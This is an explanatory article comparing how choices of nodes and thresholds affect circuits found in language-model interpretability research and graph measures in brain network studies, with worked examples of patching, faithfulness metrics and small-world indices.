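# How the choice of nodes and thresholds shapes the circuits found in neural networks

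## What a circuit is and which choices go into drawing one

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that accounts for one thing the network does. Researchers draw it as a graph whose nodes are pieces of the network and whose edges show how one piece influences another. Most work on circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how trained networks compute their outputs. Much of it concerns language models, which are far too large to study whole.

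In a well-known example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the model scores it above "John" 99.3% of the time. Wang and colleagues traced most of this ability to 26 of the model's parts. Some detect that "John" has occurred twice, others steer later parts away from "John", and a last group copies the remaining name to the output.

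The graph of a circuit depends on both the network and the researcher's choices. The researcher must decide what counts as a node before the search starts, and later the minimum strength a node needs to stay in the graph. Neuroscientists who map the brain as a network faced the same problem earlier.

### From a transformer to a graph

Nearly all language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. A higher logit means a higher probability.

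Each layer has two kinds of component. Attention heads move information from one token's position to another. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on one position at a time. It expands the vector into a longer list of hidden values, applies a simple non-linear function, and projects the result back to the original length. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes every component as reading from the vector and adding its output to it. The vector at any depth is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and everything that components have added since. The paper calls this running sum the residual stream and treats it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own.

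What a head in layer 2 adds to the residual stream stays in the sum unless something later cancels it, so a head in layer 9 can read it directly. Every component therefore has a possible edge to every component downstream, including those many layers away. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) gives a total of 32,491 edges for GPT-2 small, which has 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. This total depends on the choice to count each head's three inputs separately. Two of the inputs determine which tokens the head draws on, and the third determines what it copies. If each head had a single input, the same model would have 11,611 edges.

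### Neurons, superposition and features

In this graph, an MLP block is one node containing thousands of hidden values, called neurons. A researcher who wants a finer picture can make each neuron a separate node. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) also uses "neuron" for single coordinates of a block's output or of the residual stream, so two papers that both report "neuron circuits" may have counted different things as neurons.

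Single neurons are often hard to describe. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition. A network can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, spread over many neurons.

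In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in a very small network that had to store five concepts in two dimensions and read them back. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent from 90% of the inputs, the network stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so when one concept is active, its neighbours appear faintly active too. The network can tolerate this interference because rare concepts seldom occur together. More dimensions make room for many more concepts, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

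Superposition remains a hypothesis about why neurons in large language models are polysemantic, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) present it as one in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that neurons can also be polysemantic when concepts are at right angles to one another, if the concepts' directions are rotated away from the neuron axes. In both cases, the remedy is to look for the concepts' directions, which researchers learn from the model's activations. Each learned direction is a feature, and the full set is a dictionary.

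Researchers usually learn features with one of two kinds of network. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructs an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, the dictionary for a layer of 512 neurons had more than 4,000 features. A transcoder is built similarly, but it reads an MLP block's input and predicts the block's output, so it imitates a step of computation rather than describing a single activation. *Circuit Tracing* introduced the cross-layer transcoder, whose features write to several layers, and used it in place of the MLP blocks to draw attribution graphs, each of which covers a single prompt.

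No dictionary reproduces the activations exactly. The SAEs of Marks and colleagues missed between 1% and 15% of the variance, and the researchers included the missing part in their graphs as error nodes. Each feature is a product of training the dictionary, and it may match a concept that the model uses or only one piece of that concept.

### A circuit search from start to finish

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, wrote down the procedure that circuit studies had been following, and *MechRL* (2026) repeats it almost unchanged. Automated methods do only the pruning, and the researcher decides everything before that step.

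The search begins with a behaviour, a set of prompts that elicit it, and a metric, which is a number that measures how strongly the behaviour appears. For the Mary-and-John sentences, the usual metric is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", which averages 3.56 in GPT-2 small. Most methods also need corrupted prompts, which have the same form but lack the behaviour or call for a different answer. Even for this one task, researchers corrupt the prompts differently. Wang and colleagues filled the sentences with three unrelated names. Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John" to a third name, so the model has no basis for choosing between "Mary" and "John". Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, swapped the two names, which reverses the answer. The choice affects what a search can find. After a swap, one name still occurs twice, so a node that detects only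 that a name is repeated behaves the same in both versions, and the search assigns it no importance.

Next the researcher chooses whether the nodes are components, neurons or features, and whether one head at two token positions counts as one node or two. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five models for circuits of both components and neurons. The models had between 234 and 1,188 components, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. The circuit cannot include anything left out at this stage. Wang and colleagues searched only attention heads, so the Mary-and-John circuit contains only heads, even though GPT-2 small could no longer do the task once they removed all the MLP blocks after the first layer.

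Then comes scoring. The direct way to learn whether a node matters is to change it. In patching, the researcher runs the model on a clean prompt, overwrites the node's activation with its value on another prompt, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and records the change in the metric:

$$\text{effect of } a = m(\text{clean prompt, with } a \text{ set to } a_{\text{patch}}) - m(\text{clean prompt})$$

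Replacing a node's output with zero or an average is usually called ablation. Researchers also have to choose which substitute to use. Zero is simple, but later components may rely on a node's average output as a constant. Wang and colleagues found that zeros gave noisy results, so they used averages. Conmy and colleagues prefer values from corrupted prompts, following an argument that zeros and averages both push the model into states it would not otherwise reach. Neither preference holds everywhere. On two tiny transformers built to run a known algorithm, Conmy and colleagues' automatic search did badly with corrupted values but recovered the circuit perfectly with zeros.

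Patching needs a separate run for every node or edge, so many searches now estimate the effect from a gradient, the rate at which the metric responds to a very small change in the activation. Multiplied by the full change that patching would make, it gives

$$\text{estimated effect of } a = (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}}) \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

for all nodes at once, at the cost of two forward passes through the model and one backward pass. Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applies this product to edges. EAP-IG, from Hanna and colleagues, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and the clean input, because the slope at the clean input can be flat even where a larger change would matter. Relevance patching (RelP), from Rezaei Jafari and colleagues,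 replaces the gradient with a coefficient that rules for each type of layer pass backward through the model, with the aim of keeping the total attribution constant from layer to layer.

The estimates vary widely in accuracy. For EAP on a small model, Syed and colleagues found only a weak relation to real patching (R² of 0.27). For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that the correlation with patching was 0.006 for the plain gradient estimate and 0.956 for RelP. Inaccurate estimates can still produce a good circuit. Averaged over three tasks, EAP matched circuits that people had found by hand better than the patching-based search of Conmy and colleagues did. Most edges are irrelevant to any given task, as Hanna and colleagues observe, so the estimates mainly need to rank the few important ones above the rest.

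The choice of metric can also rule out a scoring method. Conmy and colleagues recommend the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched model's predictions have moved from the original ones. Before any patch, the divergence is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is also zero. EAP relies on that gradient and would therefore give every edge a score of zero.

After scoring the nodes or edges, researchers remove the weak ones, either by setting a threshold or by keeping a fixed number. They often make this choice partly to keep the circuit readable. For one grammatical task, Marks and colleagues set the threshold high to leave few enough nodes to label by hand. The resulting graph had 86 nodes and recovered about a fifth of the model's performance. Researchers then test what is left and, according to Conmy and colleagues, repeat the process with slightly different prompts or nodes until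 they judge the explanation satisfactory.

### Faithfulness and completeness

The standard test ablates everything outside the circuit. Let $m(C)$ be the average metric in that condition, $m(M)$ the metric for the whole model, and $m(\varnothing)$ the metric with every node ablated. Marks and colleagues define

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Suppose the whole model scores 4.0, the fully ablated model 1.0 and the circuit alone 3.4. The circuit recovers 2.4 of the 3.0 points at stake, a faithfulness of 0.8. Completeness is the same fraction for everything except the circuit:

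$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If ablating the circuit brings the metric down to 1.3, completeness is 0.1. Despite the name, a lower completeness score is better. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a perfect circuit has faithfulness 1 and completeness 0. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still treats faithfulness and completeness as the standard protocol.

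A thought experiment from Wang and colleagues shows why faithfulness alone is not enough. Suppose a model has two identical circuits side by side, either of which is enough for the task. A search that finds only one of them has a faithfulness of 1. But if that circuit is ablated, the other still performs the task, so completeness is also 1, which is as bad as having found nothing. GPT-2 small comes close to this case. When Wang and colleagues knocked out the heads that copy the name, the metric fell by only 5% because other heads took over the copying.

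Older figures use a different scale. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the difference between the model's score and the circuit's. The difference was 0.46 and the full model scored 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Their completeness test was stricter than the later ratio. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, for many different sets of heads, and checked whether the two scores stayed close. Their circuit passed with random sets but failed with sets chosen to expose a difference.

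### Comparing two circuits

Researchers mostly compare the nodes of two circuits with the Jaccard index, which is the number of nodes the circuits share divided by the number of nodes that appear in at least one of them. If one circuit has heads A, B, C and D and another has C, D and E, they share two heads out of five, and the index is 0.4. The index also depends on the circuits' relative sizes, so a circuit of 20 nodes that lies wholly inside one of 100 scores only 0.2.

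Li and Subramani used the index to compare the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found on the same models and tasks. The two methods' circuits overlapped at 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks overlapped at 0.56, so changing the scoring method changed the list of nodes more than changing the task did.

A choice can change more than the list of components in a circuit. It can also change the causal effect, meaning what happens to the model's behaviour when someone keeps or ablates the circuit, and the verbal explanation of what the nodes do. One of these can change without the others changing.

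The nodes in a circuit can change with little change in its effect. Wang and colleagues built a reduced version of their circuit, leaving out the heads that take over when others are knocked out and the heads that work against the right answer. It matched the full model's performance about as closely as the complete circuit did. Overlap is a poor guide to effect in other cases too. Hanna and colleagues compared a circuit for naming categories ("diamonds, and other" calls for "gems") with one for naming a country's capital city. Their node overlap was 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. The category circuit was much larger, which probably explains part of the gap.

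The explanation of a node can change while the node stays the same. Induction heads are named for continuing repeated patterns, such as promoting "B" after "A B … A". In the Mary-and-John circuit, their output instead carries the position of the first "John" to later heads. A researcher's description of these heads would therefore depend on the prompts studied. Shi and colleagues warn that a network need not use a feature that words describe well, so a good description doesn't establish an effect. Different nodes can also lead to the same explanation. Two researchers, one working with heads and the other with learned features, could both conclude that the model finds the repeated name and outputs the other one. The Jaccard index of their circuits would still be zero, because a head and a feature are never the same node.

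## How nodes and thresholds changed results in brain network research

A brain map with 90 regions shares no nodes with one with 4,000, so neuroscientists usually compare them using numbers that summarise the whole graph, such as how tightly its nodes cluster. These numbers depend heavily on how many regions researchers draw and where they set the threshold for discarding weak connections.

### From a scan to a graph

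Most of this research uses functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood oxygen as an indirect measure of neural activity. Volunteers usually lie in the scanner without a task, a condition called the resting state. The scanner records a signal from each voxel, a cube of tissue a few millimetres wide.

The researcher first chooses a parcellation, a division of the brain into regions that will serve as nodes. Many researchers take one from a published atlas, most often the AAL (Automated Anatomical Labeling) atlas, which has 90 regions. Others make every voxel a node. The researcher then averages the signal within each region and computes the correlation between every pair of regions over the length of the scan. With 90 regions there are 4,005 pairs. To turn these correlations into a graph, the researcher sets a threshold and draws an edge between each pair whose correlation is above it. Anatomical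 networks are built the same way, except that their connection strengths come from diffusion MRI, which traces bundles of nerve fibres.

Several measures describe the resulting network. Density is the share of possible edges that exist. If the researcher keeps the strongest tenth of the 4,005 pairs, the density is 0.1 and the average region has about nine edges. The number of edges a region has is its degree, and regions with an unusually high degree are hubs. The clustering coefficient is the chance that two neighbours of a region are also neighbours of each other. Path length is the average number of edges on the shortest route between two regions.

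A small-world network combines high clustering with short paths. The standard model, from Watts and Strogatz, starts with a ring of nodes, each joined only to the nodes near it, and redirects a small fraction of the edges to random places. A few such shortcuts shorten the routes across the ring a great deal and leave most of the local clustering intact. To measure how far a brain network has this property, researchers compare its clustering $C$ and path length $L$ with those of a random network that has the same number of nodes and edges:

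$$\sigma = \frac{C / C_{\text{rand}}}{L / L_{\text{rand}}}$$

By the usual convention, a network with an index above 1 is small-world.

### Why the number of regions matters

In a random network, two neighbours of a node are no more likely to share an edge than any other pair, so the clustering coefficient is about $k/N$, where $k$ is the average degree and $N$ the number of nodes. Suppose a brain network has an average degree of 10 and a clustering coefficient of 0.5. With 90 nodes, the random network's clustering coefficient is about 0.11, and the brain network's is 4.5 times as high. With 4,000 nodes, the random value is 0.0025 and the ratio is 200. The ratio rises because the random value falls, even though the surroundings of a typical node could be identical in the two brain networks.

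Path length does little to offset this, because a small-world network's paths are nearly as short as a random network's. *Comparing Brain Networks of Different Size and Connectivity Density Using Graph Theory* (van Wijk, Stam and Daffertshofer, 2010) showed that the small-world index of such networks rises in proportion to the number of nodes if the average degree stays the same. Holding density constant works better, because at a density of 0.1 the random clustering is about 0.1 whether the network has 90 nodes or 4,000, so the ratio in the example is 5 both times. In the paper's simulations, clustering and path length changed much less with size at constant density, although some other measures became more sensitive to it.

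Van Wijk and colleagues also tried this on real data, an anatomical network of 998 regions averaged over five people. Merging the regions into 66 larger ones reduced the network's small-world index from 7.84 to 1.84. To test whether size alone could explain the drop, they simulated Watts–Strogatz networks of both sizes, with the same fraction of redirected edges in each. The real drop fell outside the simulated range. They could not tell whether merging the regions had changed the network's organisation as well as its size, or whether the Watts–Strogatz model was simply a poor description of a brain.

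In another set of anatomical networks, the index rose from 1.9 with the AAL atlas to 53.6 with 4,000 randomly drawn regions. With the number of regions fixed, different ways of drawing the boundaries gave consistent values, so the number of regions affected the index more than the boundaries did.

Functional networks are affected too. Fornito, Zalesky and Bullmore (2010), in *Network scaling effects in graph analytic studies of human resting-state fMRI data*, scanned 30 healthy volunteers and divided each brain in seven ways, into 84 to 4,320 regions. The networks looked small-world at every resolution, but clustering, path length and the small-world index varied considerably. The differences between individuals also varied with resolution, which is more troublesome. If a finer atlas multiplied everyone's index by the same factor, researchers could still rank people by it, but when the differences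 between people depend on the atlas, a correlation between the index and a symptom, for example, may appear with one atlas and not with another.

The choice of nodes can matter for diagnosis. In *Classification of multiple sclerosis clinical profiles using machine learning*, Barile, Ashtari and colleagues (2022) built networks from the thickness of the cortex in 90 patients and trained classifiers on six graph measures. They report that the F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) for distinguishing relapsing-remitting from primary progressive multiple sclerosis was 0.69 with an atlas of 68 regions and 0.83 with one of 360. The region borders also differ between the two atlases, so the number of regions may not fully explain the difference in scores.

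### Small-world networks without shortcuts

Lacy and Robinson (2020), in *Effects of parcellation and threshold on brain connectivity measures*, showed that a network can pass the small-world test without having any shortcuts, so the fact that the brain looked small-world at all seven resolutions does not prove that it has them.

One study modelled a brain in which the chance of a connection between two neurons depends only on distance and falls exponentially with it. The study then grouped the neurons into regions and kept only the strongest connections between regions. A region in a typical atlas contains at least ten million neurons, so random variation averages out and nearly all the strongest connections are between regions that lie close together. Even with almost no long-range edges, the model had a small-world index well above 1 at densities below 0.1. It also counted as small-world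 at densities from 0.05 to 0.6 on a second index, which compares clustering with that of a regular lattice.

On a ring, the number of steps needed to reach a typical node grows in proportion to the number of nodes. In a solid ball, it grows only with the cube root of that number, so a thousand times as many nodes makes the paths about ten times as long. A network that fills three-dimensional space therefore has fairly short paths even if every edge joins neighbours. On an index designed around rings and random graphs, these short paths count as evidence of a small world.

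The brain's neurons may still form a small-world network. Long-range fibres exist, but short-range ones greatly outnumber them, so a threshold on strength removes most of the long-range edges that a researcher would need to settle the question. A graph of 100 regions can therefore look small-world whether or not the neurons in those regions form a small-world network.

The model has no cortical folds or separate hemispheres, but it reproduces much of what Fornito and colleagues measured. At densities above 0.15, its clustering coefficients were within 0.02 of theirs for every parcellation that Lacy and Robinson compared. The match required regions spread through a solid ball, and regions on a spherical shell fitted worse, although the cortex is a sheet. The fit is good evidence that distance and thresholding account for much of the pattern in the data, but weaker evidence that the model has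 the right shape.

Lacy and Robinson also used the model to reconcile published results that seemed to conflict. One study had found a clustering coefficient of 0.30 with 54 regions at a density of 0.073. Achard, Salvador and colleagues (2006), in *A Resilient, Low-Frequency, Small-World Human Brain Functional Network*, had found 0.53 with 90 regions at a density of 0.10. With the same numbers of regions and densities, the model gives 0.44 and 0.54, so these settings explain part of the gap, but 0.44 is still well above 0.30. The model's networks also begin to break into disconnected pieces when the number of regions multiplied by the density is below about 5, and for the 54-region network this product is only 3.9. The product is almost the same as the average degree, so the rule amounts to requiring an average of about five edges per region.

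### Fixed-strength and fixed-density thresholds

*Graph theoretical analysis of complex networks in the brain*, a 2007 review, describes a finger-tapping study that was probably the first to apply graph theory to fMRI data. The researchers who ran that study noticed that the threshold significantly influenced their results. Since then, most researchers have used one of two kinds of threshold. A fixed-strength (absolute) threshold applies the same cutoff to everyone, such as a correlation of 0.3. A fixed-density (proportional) threshold keeps the same percentage of connections in each person, starting with the strongest. Either kind can produce a difference between patients and healthy controls that has little to do with how their brains are organised.

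If the threshold is a fixed correlation strength, the number of edges varies between people. Suppose 400 pairs of regions have correlations above 0.3 in a typical control but only 300 do in a typical patient, because the patient's correlations are all slightly weaker. The patient's graph is sparser, and a sparser graph tends to have less clustering and longer paths even if the pattern of connections is the same. Van Wijk and colleagues had this problem in their own recordings of brain activity from 20 people gripping with one hand or both, in six conditions. Clustering and path length differed clearly between conditions, but so did the average degree, and they could not separate the two effects.

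Garrison, Scheinost and colleagues (2015), in *The (in)stability of functional brain network measures across thresholds*, found that measures were unstable across fixed-strength thresholds. A group difference could reverse, with patients scoring higher than controls at one cutoff and lower at another. Measures were more stable across fixed-density thresholds. *Proportional thresholding in resting-state fMRI functional connectivity* gives the original argument for fixed-density thresholds, which is that groups cannot differ in their number of edges if every graph has the same density.

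But when the number of edges is fixed, one edge can enter the graph only if another drops out. If a patient's graph must contain exactly 400 edges and one region's connections grow stronger, some of them will enter the top 400 and replace connections elsewhere that are as strong as before. Hallquist and Hillary (2018), in *Graph theory approaches to functional network organization in brain disorders*, simulated this effect and named it "whack-a-node". They generated data for 50 patients and 50 controls, and repeated this 100 times. In the patients, they clearly strengthened the connections of three regions and weakened those of three others too little to be statistically significant. Then they compared the regions' degrees between the groups. The table gives the average t statistic. Values beyond about ±2 count as significant, and a negative value means that patients had the lower degree.

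| How the edges were defined | Strengthened regions | Slightly weakened regions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed density | 12.4 | −6.5 |
| Fixed strength | 6.4 | −1.8 |
| Fixed strength, with a statistical correction for density | 12.4 | −6.6 |
| No threshold, correlations kept as weights | 5.5 | not significant |

Fixing the density made a negligible weakening look like a strong result. The edges that drop out are those just above the cutoff, and slightly weakened regions are the most likely to lose them. Correcting for density afterwards had the same effect, because it also treats the groups as if they had equal numbers of edges. Regions that the simulation did not alter showed no difference under either kind of threshold.

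The misleading result appeared at every density that Hallquist and Hillary tried, and grew as density increased. This complicates the case for fixed density, because a finding can be stable across thresholds when the method makes the same error at each one. They tested only one set of conditions and describe the simulation as a proof of concept, so it cannot be used to estimate how often such errors occur in published work. Fixed density also causes a problem when one group has weaker correlations overall. To reach the required number of edges in that group, the researcher has to include some correlations that are probably noise.

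Keeping the correlations as weights avoids the cutoff, and in the simulation it also avoided the misleading result. But it does not make networks comparable in general. Van Wijk and colleagues point out that groups can differ in average weight as well as in number of edges, and that both differences affect the graph measures.

### Variation between studies

Hallquist and Hillary also surveyed 106 fMRI studies of brain disorders, from Alzheimer's disease to depression. The studies used at least 50 different parcellations, with between 10 and 67,632 nodes. A quarter of the studies used 90 nodes, and every other node count appeared in fewer than 5%. About half thresholded only by strength and about a third only by density. The handling of negative correlations was unclear in 57% of the studies. Only 27% reported the average degree, which readers need to judge whether a difference in clustering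 merely reflected a difference in the number of edges.

When two of these studies disagree about the same disease, nobody can tell whether the disagreement comes from differences in the patients or in how the graphs were built. Hallquist and Hillary concluded that a formal meta-analysis of the field was virtually impossible.

Luppi and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic evaluation of fMRI data-processing pipelines for consistent functional connectomics*, later compared 768 ways of turning the same resting-state scans into networks. These combined different parcellations and definitions of a connection, with and without a step that removes the signal common to the whole brain. With no true network to compare against, they judged the methods partly by whether two scans of the same person gave similar networks. A method could pass that test by producing the same graph for everybody, so they also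 required sensitivity to differences between people and to experimental effects. Methods also had to resist distortion from head movement. An earlier version of the work, *Converging on consistent functional connectomics*, explains that they compared networks using portrait divergence, which measures the difference between the topologies of two whole graphs rather than a single property such as clustering. The methods varied enormously and systematically in how well they met the criteria, so researchers can use the results to avoid the bad ones.

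Some of the variation arises before anyone chooses an atlas, when researchers clean and align the raw scans. In *Moving beyond processing and analysis-related variation*, Xinhui Li and colleagues (2024) compared five independently developed programs for this step. The programs' results agreed only moderately, even on identical data.

### Findings that held

Other results held when the method changed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2015) analysed scans of 54 healthy young adults with *GRETNA*, a software toolbox that lets researchers switch between atlases, thresholds and types of network. Across the strategies they tried, they found small-world organisation, modules (groups of regions with many edges among themselves and few to the rest) and highly connected hubs.

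Researchers had disagreed about degree distributions, which record how many nodes have each number of edges. Networks of brain regions seemed to follow a different distribution from networks of voxels. *Degree distributions in mesoscopic and macroscopic functional brain networks* (2009) compared the two kinds using the same fMRI data. Both followed the same family of distributions, a power law that falls off faster at high degrees, though the finer networks came closer to a pure power law.

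Small errors in region borders also have a limited effect on many measures. Bottino, Lucignani and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Spatial Stability of Functional Networks*, using scans of 110 healthy people and two atlases, with 64 and 150 regions. For each person and atlas, they made 100 altered versions in which a random 30% of the regions expanded into their neighbours. Of 27 graph measures, path length, density, closeness centrality (how near a node is to all others) and transitivity (a form of clustering) changed least. Katz and Bonacich centrality, which rate a node by the importance of the nodes it connects to, changed most. Several measures became less stable as the threshold rose. The test kept the number of regions fixed, which makes it a much smaller change than going from 84 regions to 4,320.

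Broad descriptions of the network are thus more stable than exact values across choices of nodes and thresholds, but that stability can be uninformative. Lacy and Robinson's model suggests that brain networks could appear small-world with every atlas merely because brains occupy three-dimensional space. A summary of the whole graph can also be stable because it misses important differences within the graph. In a second simulation, Hallquist and Hillary strengthened connections within one large brain system in patients and within two others in controls. The groups differed clearly within these systems, with a t statistic of 33 for one of them, but their small-world indices did not differ.

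The evidence for modules is stronger because some of it comes from a method that doesn't use a graph. In *Consistency of Network Modules in Resting-State fMRI Connectome Data*, Moussa, Steen and colleagues (2012) built voxel-level networks for 194 people and found that some modules recurred from person to person. These modules corresponded to brain systems that researchers also find with independent component analysis, which separates the signal into sources without nodes, edges or a threshold.

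### Remedies

Researchers commonly repeat an analysis across a range of thresholds. In Hallquist and Hillary's survey, 29% of the studies did this with densities and 26% with connection strengths. Researchers can do the same with the pruning threshold of a model's graph. A sweep will expose a result that depends on a single cutoff, but not the whack-a-node effect, which is present at every density.

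Another remedy is to compare each brain network with null networks, which are randomised but keep the same number of nodes and edges, and often each node's degree. This shows whether clustering is higher than expected by chance, but it doesn't make networks of different sizes comparable, because the random benchmark changes with size, as in the example with 90 and 4,000 nodes. Van Wijk and colleagues found that the clustering of small-world networks depended more on size after dividing by the random value than before. Matching the degree of each node hardly helped. Lacy and Robinson recommend null networks that occupy space in the same way as the brain, so that proximity alone can't make the real network look unusual. They also point to a method that keeps the strongest edges at each distance, which preserves some long-range edges.

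Hallquist and Hillary suggest analyzing the same data with at least two parcellations, one of them a standard shared across the field. They expect modules and hubs to be more robust than path length or efficiency. They also advise against very coarse atlases, because many network properties stabilize once a parcellation has between 200 and 400 regions. Van Wijk and colleagues likewise saw several measures level off above 200 nodes or an average degree of 25. They reviewed all the corrections they could find, including some from social network research, and concluded that none allowed a fully unbiased comparison.

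### How far the comparison with circuits goes

An edge in a functional brain network is usually a correlation between two regions' activity, as it was in 77% of the studies that Hallquist and Hillary surveyed. Two regions may be correlated because one influences the other, because a third drives both, or because the person moved during the scan. Partial correlation removes what two regions share with the rest of the network, but it produces a different graph and sometimes different hubs. An edge in a neural network's circuit is meant to be an influence in one direction, on one behaviour. Researchers can test for that influence because they can read the model's activations exactly, replace one, and rerun the same input with everything else unchanged, which they can't do with a moment of a person's brain activity.

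Circuit researchers who suspect that a threshold has removed an important node from a circuit can ablate that node in the model and measure what happens. Brain researchers lack this test. Luppi and colleagues had no true network to check against, so they had to judge networks by their consistency and sensitivity. The inflated small-world index is also mostly a problem for neuroscience, since circuit studies seldom base their conclusions on whole-graph measures of that kind.

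The effects of thresholds carry over to circuits more directly. When a circuit keeps a fixed number of edges, an edge that strengthens on one set of prompts can displace another whose effect has not changed, just as in a brain network with fixed density. A fixed cutoff instead lets the circuit's size vary, which affects the Jaccard index.

The nodes are a less exact parallel. A brain atlas normally divides voxels into regions that don't overlap. Attention heads and neurons don't overlap either, and the model's architecture fixes their borders. But learned features do overlap, and their number and directions depend on how the dictionary was trained. They are also less exact than the model's activations, which the dictionary only approximates.

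## Whole components or single neurons as nodes

The nodes of a circuit can be existing parts of a language model's architecture, either whole components (attention heads and MLP blocks) or single neurons inside the MLP blocks. Li and Subramani searched for both kinds of circuit in the same models and tasks. Component circuits were very similar across prompts, but also across tasks. Neuron circuits differed between tasks, but few of their neurons recurred across prompts for the same task.

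### Measuring consistency and specificity

Four of the six tasks were adding two-digit numbers (Addition), evaluating expressions such as "true and (false or true)" (Boolean Logic), completing the Mary-and-John sentences (indirect object identification, or IOI), and answering multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage (CopyColors). The other two were answering the easy and the harder science exam questions in the ARC collection. The five models came from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had between 2.6 and 4 billion parameters.

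For each task, Li and Subramani scored every node separately on 1,000 prompts and kept the top 10% for each prompt. The task's circuit was the set of nodes that made the top 10% on at least half of the prompts. Reuse is the average share of a prompt's own circuit $C_i$ that also belongs to the task circuit $S$:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

If 21 of the 24 nodes in a prompt's circuit are also in the task circuit, reuse for that prompt is 87.5%.

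To measure necessity, or whether the model needs the task circuit, the researchers set all the circuit's nodes to zero and recorded the model's accuracy on 200 new prompts. Removing any large set of nodes does some damage, so as a control they also ablated a random set from outside the circuit, matched in number and type of component.

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy with control ablated} - \text{accuracy with circuit ablated}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

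The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when the researchers ablate its own circuit, minus the average accuracy it loses when they ablate the other five tasks' circuits. For example, if accuracy on Addition drops 60 points when they ablate the Addition circuit and an average of 55 points when they ablate the others, the gap is 5 points.

| | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
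| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Under EAP-IG, ablating another task's component circuit did almost exactly as much harm as ablating the task's own. Ablating the few neurons that recurred did a lot of harm, mostly to their own task. Replacing activations with averages instead of zeros gave similar results, with gaps of 1.6 and 6.9 points for components and 36.1 and 30.7 for neurons.

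Requiring a node to appear on only half of the prompts is lenient. When nodes had to appear on 85% of the prompts, neuron reuse was practically zero, while component reuse under EAP-IG still averaged 61%. Low reuse doesn't mean that a second search on new prompts would produce a different task circuit.

### Tasks that did not fit

For Boolean Logic, ablating the circuit lowered accuracy only slightly more than ablating the control, whether the nodes were whole components or single neurons. This is probably because some models could barely do the task. Gemma 2 2B chose correctly between two possible answers 51% of the time, which is close to guessing, so ablation had little room to lower its accuracy.

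All five models answered every IOI prompt correctly, and ablating the IOI neuron circuit left their accuracy unchanged. A preliminary experiment on Gemma 2 2B, with SAE features as nodes, suggests why. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features that recurred on at least half of the IOI prompts, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated the top 10% of features for each individual prompt, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, a more than 160,000-fold drop in probability. They concluded that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. When the answer varies between prompts, a rule that keeps only recurring nodes will therefore discard some of the nodes that select it.

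On the other measures, features behaved much like neurons. Their average reuse was 17%, compared with 9% for neurons in the same model. Components had at least 91% reuse on every task. Most of the difference in reuse between features and neurons came from Addition, where it was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. Specificity gaps were almost equal, at 28% of the intact model's accuracy for features and 30% for neurons. These results come from one model with one set of SAEs, and they do not show whether features have other advantages over neurons.

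### Why component circuits overlap

Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a tenth of its components is about 24 nodes. MLP blocks made up 93.5% and 98.5% of the circuits found with EAP-IG in the two Gemma models. If two circuits each consisted of 24 of the 26 MLP blocks, they would share at least 22, giving a Jaccard index of at least 0.85. The measured overlaps in these models ranged from 0.62 to 1.00, and the circuits for Boolean Logic and IOI were identical.

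One MLP block in this model contains 9,216 neurons, and under superposition it can hold features for many unrelated tasks. Two tasks that rely on different features in the same block share a node in a component circuit, even if they have no neuron in common. Superposition may also explain why so few neurons recur within a task. If each concept is spread over many neurons, prompts with different numbers or names will activate different combinations of them.

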